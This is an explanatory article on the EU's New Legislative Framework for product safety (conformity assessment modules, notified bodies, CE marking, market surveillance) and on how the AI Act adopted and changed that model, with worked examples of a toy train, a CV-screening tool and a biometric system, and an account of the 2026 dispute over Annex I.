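# The EU's New Legislative Framework as the Template for the AI Act

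## How does the New Legislative Framework let a product onto the EU market?

The New Legislative Framework (NLF) is the European Union's common design for product-safety law. The EU adopted it in 2008 and has since used it for toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and many other goods. A law based on it states the results a product must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The maker shows that the product complies, in some cases with an outside assessor, and then marks it with the letters CE. The product may then be sold in every member state.

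In 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a law on artificial intelligence with the same design as the New Legislative Framework. That law, the AI Act, has been in force since 2024. It has some procedures of its own, which are hard to follow unless the reader knows how a product without AI reaches the market.

DG GROW, the Commission's Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs, is responsible for the framework and its common rules. It has been consulting on how to update them, as LexisNexis reported in *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*. Manufacturers declare that their own products comply with the rules, and national authorities check some of them afterwards. Neither DG GROW nor any other EU body approves products under the framework.

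### From detailed rules to the 2008 package

The framework grew out of a trade problem. When each country writes its own safety rules for toys or pressure cookers, a manufacturer has to redesign and retest its products for each country, and a government can shut out foreign goods with a rule about plugs or paint. The EU first replaced the national rules with equally detailed European ones that specified dimensions and test methods. The Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this the "Old Approach". It was slow because national ministers had to agree unanimously on technical details, and the technology had often changed by the time they did.

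In May 1985 the ministers adopted what they called the New Approach. From then on, directives would contain only essential requirements, the binding results a product must achieve. European standards bodies would work out the technical detail, but manufacturers would remain free to meet the requirements in some other way.

Governments wanted to use the New Approach more widely, but two decades of separate directives had made the law inconsistent. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), directives used the same terms with different definitions or none, and the outside bodies that certified products did not all perform to the same level. In November 2003 the Council, where the governments meet, acknowledged the need for a clearer framework. The 2008 package followed, consisting of two acts with very different legal force.

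*Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* is directly binding. It governs accreditation, the official check on whether testing and certification bodies are competent, and sets the general principles of CE marking. It also used to contain the rules on market surveillance, the checks that public authorities make on products already on sale. In 2019 lawmakers moved those rules into a separate act, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which has applied since July 2021.

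Decision 768/2008/EC provides a template for lawmakers and places no duties on firms by itself. Its first annex contains model articles with blanks. One requires manufacturers to keep their documents for a "period to be specified", and another refers to requirements in a law yet to be named. People drafting a law on lifts or toys copy these articles and fill in the blanks, and the duties bind manufacturers only once they are part of that law. Lawmakers have no legal duty to use the model. The recitals describe it as "a clear political commitment", and lawmakers may depart from it where a sector needs something different, as long as they justify the departure. The recitals' examples of such sectors include medicines, food and chemicals, which already had comprehensive systems of their own.

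*New legislative framework*, a web page by the European Commission's DG GROW, lists 30 laws that follow the framework or build on it. They cover products such as fireworks, fertilisers, batteries and drones. The AI Act is number 28 on the list.

### From requirement to CE marking

First, the European Parliament and the Council write the essential requirements into the law for each sector. The wording has to be precise enough to create legal obligations. According to the recitals of the Decision, it should also allow someone to judge a product where no standard exists or where the maker has chosen not to follow one. Otherwise, makers would in practice have to follow the standards, which are meant to be voluntary.

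Next the Commission asks one of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a harmonised standard, a technical document that turns a requirement into things an engineer can measure. Committees of experts, many from industry, write it. This takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed measures to cut that to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

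Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard enjoy a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume they meet the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers sharp edges but not fire, a maker who follows it must still show by other evidence that the product will not burn too easily. A member state or the Commission can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

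When no suitable standard is available, several newer laws allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself. David Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *European product act*, describes these specifications as an increasingly common fall-back. It reports that industry groups dislike them because the groups want industry to keep control of standard-setting.

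The manufacturer must carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements, or have it carried out. In EU law, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name, so a supermarket with an own-brand kettle is a manufacturer. An importer or distributor who alters a product in a way that may affect its compliance also becomes one. The Decision gives the manufacturer this duty because nobody else knows the design and production process as well. For the same reason, the manufacturer keeps the duty even where the law also requires an outside body to take part.

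Much of the assessment involves building a technical file. Under the Decision's model procedures, the file contains a description of the product, its drawings, a risk analysis, calculations and test reports. It also lists the harmonised standards the maker applied, in full or in part, and explains how the product meets the essential requirements where the maker did not apply them. The maker normally keeps the file and must be able to show it to a national authority for ten years after the product goes on sale.

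The manufacturer then draws up a declaration of conformity, a short document stating that the product has met the requirements, and so takes legal responsibility for that claim. The CE marking comes last and must be on the product before the manufacturer or importer places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Most product duties apply at that moment. Importers and distributors have lighter duties than manufacturers. An importer must make sure that the foreign manufacturer did the assessment and has the file, and a distributor must verify that the marking, documents and instructions are there.

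The CE marking is the manufacturer's own claim that a product complies with the EU laws that require the mark. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it. Although people often read more into it, the marking does not prove that an authority has seen the product, that an independent laboratory has tested it, or that it was made in Europe. A doll made in Shenzhen needs the same mark as one made in Nuremberg. Nor does the marking guarantee that the product is safe. Under a procedure in the Decision, a government can order a product off the market if it presents a risk even though it complies with the law.

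National authorities carry out the last step, market surveillance. An authority that has reason to think a product is dangerous evaluates it against all the requirements of the relevant law and tells the responsible firm to correct any failures. If the firm does not, the authority can ban the product on its own territory, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. It informs the Commission and the other member states of the measure. If none of them objects within a set period, the measure counts as justified and the other states take equivalent action. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

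Because makers are trusted before sale, the system relies heavily on these later checks, which are few. Ashton cites Commission figures for 2024 of 102 products checked per million inhabitants, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. Customs officers checked 82 items per million imports, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of small parcels had risen sharply. In spring 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four major online marketplaces. They found 55% non-compliant, and 84% of the products tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities chose this area because they expected problems, so the percentages do not represent toys in general, but they do suggest how many unsafe or non-compliant products can reach buyers before an official check.

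### The modules

A product's module determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before sale. The modules are standard conformity assessment procedures, lettered A to H in Annex II of the Decision. Each module specifies separately who checks the design and who checks that the manufactured items match it. The notified bodies in the table below are independent assessors that a member state has designated and notified to the Commission.

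| Module | Who checks the design | Who checks production |
|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Maker | Maker |
| B: type examination | Notified body, from the documents and, as required, specimens | Nobody yet: B needs C, D, E or F to complete it |
| C: conformity to type (after B) | Notified body, under B | Maker |
| D: production quality assurance (after B) | Notified body, under B | Maker; a notified body approves and monitors the quality system for production and final testing |
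| E: product quality assurance (after B) | Notified body, under B | Maker; a notified body approves and monitors the quality system for final inspection and testing only |
| F: product verification (after B) | Notified body, under B | Notified body, which tests every item or a statistical sample |
| G: unit verification | Notified body, for one individual product | Notified body, on that same product |
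| H: full quality assurance | Maker; a notified body approves and monitors the quality system for design | Maker; the approved quality system extends to production and testing |
| H1: full quality assurance plus design examination | Notified body examines the design itself, in addition to the quality system | As under H |

Under modules F and G, the notified body examines the products themselves. Under D, E and H, it mostly audits the firm. It approves the written procedures, carries out periodic audits and may visit unannounced. Module H suits a company that constantly brings out new designs and would otherwise need a type examination for each, but no outsider examines the individual designs. Module H1 adds a design examination by the notified body.

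The variants A1, A2, C1 and C2 add product tests by a notified body or by an accredited in-house body, which is a separate unit of the manufacturer that takes no part in designing or making the product. The variants D1, E1 and F1 let lawmakers use the production modules without first requiring a type examination.

Parliament and the Council first decide which modules a law will offer, and a maker can choose only among those. Article 4 of the Decision sets the criteria for the lawmakers' decision. The module has to suit the type of product and the kind and degree of risk, and it should not be too burdensome for the risks the law is meant to control. Where lawmakers make an outside body compulsory, they should consider the maker's need for a choice between having the quality system assessed and having the product certified. They should also lighten the procedure for custom-made goods and small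 production runs, and keep procedures consistent where several laws apply to one product. These criteria leave room for judgment, and two reasonable legislators could apply them to the same product and choose different modules, such as A and H.

### Notified bodies

Notified bodies are mostly testing and certification organisations. Such an organisation needs two separate decisions before it can issue its first official certificate. The first is about competence: each member state has a single national accreditation body, which examines the organisation and, if satisfied, issues an accreditation certificate for particular kinds of assessment. Regulation 765/2008 requires the accreditation body to operate not-for-profit, and forbids it to sell assessments or consultancy or to hold a financial interest in the organisations it judges. Accreditation bodies from other countries review its work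 through an association, the European co-operation for Accreditation.

The government makes the second decision, which is whether to designate the organisation. The organisation applies to the notifying authority of its own member state and names the products and modules it wants to handle. The authority checks that it meets the legal requirements to be independent of the products it assesses, have competent staff and carry liability insurance unless the state bears the liability. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object. Under the Decision, accreditation is the preferred evidence of competence but is not compulsory. A state may evaluate the organisation itself, but it must then send its evidence to the Commission and the other member states, which have two months to object. If none objects, the Commission gives the body an identification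 number and puts it on a public list, and the body may work for clients anywhere in the EU.

A maker who needs a type examination or an audit applies to the notified body of its choice and pays for the service, which gives the body a reason to be accommodating. The Decision contains several safeguards. The pay of managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they do or how these turn out. An applicant for module H1 must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and bodies must tell one another about the approvals they refuse or withdraw, so that a maker who fails in one country cannot conceal this when applying in another. If a body stops meeting the conditions, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its notification. The Commission can also investigate on its own initiative and request corrective measures, but only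 the national authority can withdraw the notification.

### An ordinary toy

A painted wooden train for two-year-olds, with no electronics in it, falls under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009. A new Toy Safety Regulation will replace the directive on 1 August 2030, according to *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025) by the testing company Bureau Veritas, but the choice between self-assessment and an outside examination works much the same under both.

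The maker of a wooden toy train starts by listing its hazards. A wheel might come off and lodge in a child's throat, the wood might splinter, the paint might contain lead, or the train might catch fire. For each hazard, the maker looks for a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. For toys, these are chiefly parts of the EN 71 series, which has separate parts for mechanical hazards, flammability and toxic elements that a child could swallow. If the cited standards cover every hazard and the maker applies them in full, the maker can use Module A, which doesn't involve a notified body. The maker tests the train or pays a laboratory to do it, completes the technical file, draws up the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Most toys follow this procedure, according to CEcheck's compliance guide *Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*.

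Now suppose that the maker gives the train a new kind of coupling, with a hazard that no cited standard addresses. The maker can no longer self-assess and must use modules B and C together. A notified body checks the file and a specimen of the train against the essential requirements themselves, and issues a type-examination certificate if they pass. The same happens if a suitable standard exists but the maker does not follow it in full. A fairly harmless toy with an unusual feature may therefore have to go to a notified body, even though a more hazardous toy can go through module A if the standards cover its hazards.

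After the certificate is issued, module C leaves control of production to the maker. The European Union's new *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) keeps this arrangement. Its conformity assessment annex contains only modules A, B and C, so no toy will need an outside check on the production line. However, a digital product passport will replace the declaration of conformity.

A parent in the shop cannot tell from the markings that a notified body has examined one of the two trains. Under the Decision's model rules, the body's number follows the CE marking only where the body takes part in controlling production. Under module C it does not, so both trains carry only the letters "CE".

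## What did the AI Act take from the framework, and what did it change?

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. Its rules for high-risk AI systems resemble those for toys. Before selling such a system, a company must show that the system meets legal requirements and then affix the CE marking. The Act calls this company the provider, which it defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. Product law defines a manufacturer in almost the same words.

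*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) describes the adopted Act as product safety legislation "at heart". This description is accurate for high-risk systems, which must meet the Act's full requirements because of their use or the regulated product they belong to. Other parts of the Act have no counterpart in the 2008 framework.

### Why the Commission chose product law

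In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, but it was not planning a new law. According to Smuha, it decided to legislate after the group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies asked for legal certainty.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, compares five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, one law for high-risk AI, the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, and one law for all AI regardless of risk. The Commission preferred the law for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for the rest.

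The Commission gave two main reasons for building the AI Act on the New Legislative Framework. The legal text could stay general while standards bodies kept the technical solutions up to date. And many AI systems would be parts of products that already went through a conformity assessment, so a law of the same type could use that procedure instead of disrupting it. The Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years. This was too optimistic, and the EU acknowledged the delay in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act.

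Product law was a less obvious choice for software, such as a hiring tool, that threatens people's rights more than their physical safety. The Commission considered using a product-style assessment only for safety-related AI. For other AI, developers would have had documentation duties, and the organisations using the systems would have had heavier risk-management duties. The Commission rejected this option because so much depends on how the developer designs the system. Fundamental rights law already bound the organisations using these systems but left gaps in the duties of developers.

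The Commission also considered sending every high-risk system to an outside assessor. In its public consultation, 28% of respondents supported outside assessment of high-risk applications and 21% supported self-assessment before sale. The Commission thought internal checks were reasonable at this early stage because the sector was innovative and few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. It kept outside assessment for AI in products that already needed it and added it for remote biometric identification in public places.

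### The estimated cost

The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 per system. It put this at 4–5% of an assumed average development cost of €170,000, although its own figures work out at 3.5–4.1%. Where a notified body had to review the documentation, the review would take one to two and a half days and cost another €3,000–7,500. The Commission guessed that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which put the total compliance cost at €100–500 million in 2025.

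These figures leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its design, testing and data. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included this cost and estimated a total of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system.

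CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose study the Center had drawn on, said the Center's total was too high. It estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and said only firms without one would bear the full cost. But for a start-up with its first product, even the CEPS estimate is roughly thirty to fifty times the Commission's figure for meeting the requirements.

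The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) shows that the Commission's internal reviewers were not satisfied with the costs either. In December 2020 the Board rejected the draft assessment, partly because it focused on the legal form of the options and gave too little detail about their content. In March 2021 the Board approved a revised draft but still found that it neither justified its cost levels clearly nor gave their sources.

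### DG CNECT and DG GROW

DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, led the drafting. The Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists DG CNECT's unit for robotics and AI as the contact on its cover. The Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2021) budgets €760,000 a year for DG CNECT staff. Slides by Scalzo (2021), a DG CNECT official, already list mandatory requirements and a pre-sale conformity assessment for high-risk systems. In a comment on the slides from November 2020, Scalzo summarises the plan as a horizontal, risk-based regulation combined with revised sector laws.

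There is much less evidence of what DG GROW did. It manages the framework that served as the model and was responsible for the Machinery Directive, which the Commission was revising at the same time and wanted to link to the AI law. The Scrutiny Board's opinion also mentions an interservice consultation, in which other departments comment on a draft. None of this shows that DG GROW wrote any part of the Act.

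### The borrowed parts

Recital 9 of the Act says that the rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with Regulation 765/2008, Decision 768/2008/EC and the 2019 market surveillance regulation. The table shows where the main parts of the framework appear in the proposal and in the Act adopted in 2024.

| Part | Articles in the proposal | Articles in the Act | Difference from the 2008 model |
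|---|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | 8–15 | 8–15 | Cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety |
| Manufacturer's duties (now the provider's) | 16–23 | 16–21 | Quality management system compulsory for all |
| Authorised representative | 25 | 22 | Compulsory for providers outside the EU; optional in the Decision |
| Importers | 26 | 23 | Very similar |
| Distributors | 27 | 24 | Very similar |
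| Notified bodies and their designation | 30–39 | 28–39 | Similar, with added cybersecurity requirements |
| Harmonised standards | 40 | 40 | Same presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | 41 | 41 | Not in the Decision, but common in newer product laws |
| Conformity assessment | 43, Annexes VI and VII | 43, Annexes VI and VII | Two new procedures for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
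| Declaration of conformity | 48, Annex V | 47, Annex V | Also states compliance with data protection law if the system processes personal data |
| CE marking | 49 | 48 | Digital for systems supplied digitally |
| Market surveillance | 63–68 | 74–83 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents |

Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, list seven requirements that the assessment covers, one for each of Articles 9 to 15:

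- a risk management system
- governance of the data used for training and testing
- technical documentation
- automatic logs
- information for the organisation that will use the system
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Most of these requirements come from the expert group's ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted as a checklist. The Commission left out the group's principle of environmental and social well-being because it was too vague for a legal act. Even so, the remaining requirements are more open-ended than those for a toy. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

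### Internal control and assessment by a notified body

AI inside a regulated product normally goes through that product's own procedure. The Act provides two procedures for systems that Annex III lists as high-risk because of their use.

Annex VI describes internal control, which the provider carries out alone. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It then uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It can then sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking.

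The Annex VI procedure is close to module A, which also involves no notified body. Unlike module A, it requires a quality management system. Module A makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping production in line with the documentation. Annex VI has no production stage and instead requires a check on development and later monitoring, presumably because copies of a program do not vary as physical products do.

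Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system for the design, development and testing of its listed AI systems. If it approves, it then audits the provider periodically. It also examines the technical documentation of each AI system. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and test data. It can obtain access to the model itself, including its trained parameters, only if other ways of checking have failed.

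If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. For Annex III systems, the certificate lasts at most four years and can be renewed after a new assessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The notified body must also approve later changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

The module closest to Annex VII is H1, under which a notified body also approves and audits the quality system and separately examines the design. H1 covers manufacturing and the inspection of finished goods, whereas Annex VII covers only development and testing. Unlike Annex VII, H1 has no rules on access to training data or on retraining. Under the framework, a manufacturer can often choose between an audit of its quality system and an examination of its product, but Annex VII always requires both, even for a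 system built for a single customer.

### Parts with no model in the framework

The AI Act's largest addition to the framework is the protection of fundamental rights. Essential requirements in product law usually concern health and safety, and sometimes the environment or energy use. A provider under the AI Act must also consider whether its system might discriminate or invade privacy. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage to property, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

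There was less evidence to support the list of high-risk uses than there is for most physical hazards. The European Commission admitted that representative data on harm from AI were scarce. It started from 132 uses of AI in a draft international technical report and judged them by criteria such as how severe the harm could be, whether people could opt out and whether the outcome could be reversed.

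Unlike the Decision's model articles, Article 5 bans some practices outright. A provider cannot make a banned practice lawful by completing a conformity assessment. The banned practices include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons) and building face databases by scraping images from the internet. In 2026, the European Union added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break this ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Product law treats foreseeable misuse similarly.

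Unlike the Decision, which places no duties on the people who use a product, the AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost €5,000–8,000 a year.

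The Commission decided not to require users to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because they would normally have to assess the effects on data protection anyway. Parliament and the Council added the requirement as Article 27, which applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

Providers must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database, under Articles 49 and 71. The general framework has no such register, though medical-device law does. The Commission wanted the public and the authorities to be able to look up systems that affect people's rights. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section the public cannot see.

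Systems that keep learning after sale needed another new rule, because a product-style assessment covers a system only as it is at one moment. The European Commission described its solution as broadly in line with an idea the US Food and Drug Administration put forward for medical software in 2019. The provider describes in the technical documentation how the system may change, and the first assessment covers these planned changes, so they don't require a new one later. An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment.

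This works only if the provider can tell planned changes from unplanned ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the requirements.

The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, were not in the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and Smuha attributes this mainly to the spread of generative AI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Under Articles 51 to 56, the developer of such a model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

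General-purpose AI models need no conformity assessment, declaration or CE marking, and the Commission supervises their developers directly. But as under the framework, the duties begin when the developer places the model on the market, and harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. Until such standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice. Another company that builds a high-risk system on one of these models must put that system through the full procedure.

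### A CV-screening tool

Software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants is high-risk because it falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, according to Nannini and colleagues. The Act lets providers claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but never for systems that profile people, as this software does.

The company sets up its quality management system, tests the tool for bias, for example against women or older applicants, and writes the technical documentation. It then carries out internal control under Annex VI, signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. No outsider needs to examine the tool before sale, whether or not a harmonised standard exists. The Act is more lenient here than the toy rules, under which the train with an unusual coupling had to go to a notified body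 because no standard covered it. Some other product laws, such as the one for low-voltage electrical equipment, also rely on the maker alone. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to hiring tools and other Annex III systems.

An employer that buys the tool becomes a deployer, and must tell applicants that it is using the tool and have a competent person oversee it. A town hall would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights first, whereas an ordinary private employer would not. If the provider retrains the tool on new CVs in the way its documentation describes, the original conformity assessment still holds. If the provider starts selling the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, it has changed the tool's purpose and must do a new conformity assessment.

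### A remote biometric identification system

Annex III covers software that searches camera footage for the faces of people on a reference list, if its intended use is lawful. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. Annex III excludes biometric verification, such as software that only confirms that a traveller matches their passport photo.

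For biometric systems, Article 43 makes the route depend on standards. If harmonised standards cover the requirements and the provider has applied them in full, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Common specifications, where the Commission has adopted them, can serve the same purpose. If neither exists, or if the provider has followed the standards only in part, it must use the notified body procedure in Annex VII. The same applies to any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. This is much like the rule for toys. If standards are late, more biometric systems must go to notified bodies, but the route for the CV tool stays the same.

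When a notified body has assessed a system, the body's number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can tell that someone outside the company has examined the system. The provider can normally choose the body. But if the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority, typically the data protection authority, acts as the notified body.

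## Which rules apply when AI is part of a toy, machine or medical device?

The CV tool and the face-search system are high-risk because of what people use them for. AI can also be high-risk because of the product it is part of, such as a lift, a toy or a medical scanner. The maker must then comply with both the AI Act and the law for that product. How the two laws apply together depends on where the product law appears in Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. In spring 2026 a dispute over that list delayed the whole package of amendments to the Act.

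### When AI in a product is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), the AI must meet two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law, or be such a product itself, as some diagnostic software is. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, normally by a notified body, before the product goes on sale.

A component can count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell has a safety purpose. Software that tunes a gas appliance to burn less fuel does not, but it is still a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.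 Software that learns when a household wants its heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would only cause discomfort or a higher bill. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

The 2026 amending regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers thought the old wording was unclear and risked covering too much. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, user assistance or performance. However, Article 6(1b) includes such AI if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas software is still a safety component. The change may matter most for AI whose failure could damage only property. The general definition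 still mentions property but Article 6(1b) does not, so a convenience feature that might flood a kitchen without hurting anyone appears to be no longer covered.

The second condition depends on each product law's rules about which products need outside assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) worked out which procedures are open to each category of product. The four work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. They object that most of these laws predate the AI Act and don't account for risks that AI might add. A product that didn't need a notified body before its maker added AI usually still doesn't, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the AI.

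Jacobs and colleagues found a particularly odd gap in the rules for medical devices. A custom-made device normally doesn't need to be assessed by a notified body, even in the highest risk class, unless it is an implant. AI that serves as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1). They think lawmakers probably didn't intend this.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

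Section A of the AI Act's Annex I now lists eleven laws based on the New Legislative Framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. They cover products such as toys, lifts, boats, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, alongside the product law.

Section B contains nine laws, most of them on vehicles, aviation, trains and ships' equipment. Machinery was added in 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in these products, mainly the classification rule, a new rule on real-world testing and the articles that amend the product laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for the sector.

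AI that helps keep a car in its lane may be high-risk because a fault could cause a collision, but its maker does not have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Equivalent duties will apply only once they are added to vehicle law, and Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for that.

### One assessment for both laws

Under Article 43(3), the maker of a Section A product follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The maker also takes on the provider's duties for an AI safety component, even if another company developed it. Article 8(2) lets the maker add the AI test results and documents to the files that the product law already requires, and other articles allow the same for risk management and quality management. A manufacturer of lifts with AI-controlled doors can therefore extend its existing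 procedures instead of creating separate ones.

Many product procedures involve no audit of the company's quality management system, and the original Article 43(3) did not add one. Under modules B and C, a notified body would have examined the design and a specimen, but not how the company dealt with changes in its AI. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an assessment of the quality system but deleting the checks on the AI's technical documentation. A notified body using module H could then have audited the company without testing the AI. The final text requires both the quality system assessment and the documentation checks.

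The European Union also made it easier for existing notified bodies to assess AI. A body that already works under a Section A law may assess the AI in products covered by that law if its earlier notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, a body can seek designation under both laws with one application and one assessment. A body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

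Some AI Act duties may disappear altogether. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These will list the duties that the Commission will limit because a Section A law protects people at least as well. The limits must not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The outcome depends heavily on how the Commission judges equivalence, and the regulation gives little guidance on that.

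### The dispute over Annex I

By April 2026 Parliament and the Council had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. They disagreed about how the Act should fit with product law, and the talks of 28 April collapsed for that reason, according to Conventus Law. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) also lists the details of the ban on "nudifier" apps as a main point of dispute.

Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws then in Section A to sector rules. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that neither the Council nor the Commission supported this. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes this as a key demand from Germany. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, denied that it was a concession to Germany alone, saying that companies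 across Europe had complained about the confusing rules for machines.

The case for sector law was mostly that it avoided duplication. Kokalari and industry groups argued that manufacturers already had to prove their products safe and should not have to do it again under another law. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to exempt industrial AI where possible. Another argument is that the people who write and enforce the rules for aircraft or presses know how these machines fail. The recitals of the amending regulation partly reflect this argument. They justify the machinery move by the "specific nature" of the sector and direct the Commission to respect the technical peculiarities of civil aviation.

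Supporters of a single law replied that product laws barely address the hazards AI brings. The recitals list several, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. According to Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*, civil society groups feared that an exemption would weaken protection of fundamental rights. Michael McNamara, Parliament's other lead negotiator, accepted that overlaps were a problem but warned that the sector route could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing the AI standards, feared that structural changes to the Act would invalidate some of the groundwork of the past few years.

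Neither side had much evidence about how the two laws work together, because no manufacturer had yet needed to go through the combined assessment. The duplication argument seems the weaker one, at least as the law is written, because Articles 8(2) and 43(3) already allow one set of procedures. But a small manufacturer still has to learn a second law and meet its extra requirements, some of which will overlap with what it already does.

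### Machinery

EU law now requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the essential requirements in the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the date when the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products start to apply. The new requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

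If the Commission meets the deadline, a manufacturer's duties may not change much. If it is late, AI in machines will for a time have no requirements equivalent to Articles 8 to 15. The Machinery Regulation already provides some protection. Jacobs and colleagues point out that it requires a notified body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour evolves, whether or not the maker follows standards. This rule does not cover machine learning whose behaviour stays fixed.

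The Commission is not required to carry over the deployers' duties in Article 26, which no longer apply to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine. The new requirements will be health and safety requirements, so it is uncertain how far they will protect other rights. This may matter little for many machines. If a robot's camera is worse at detecting people with dark skin, for example, that is a safety defect as well as discrimination.

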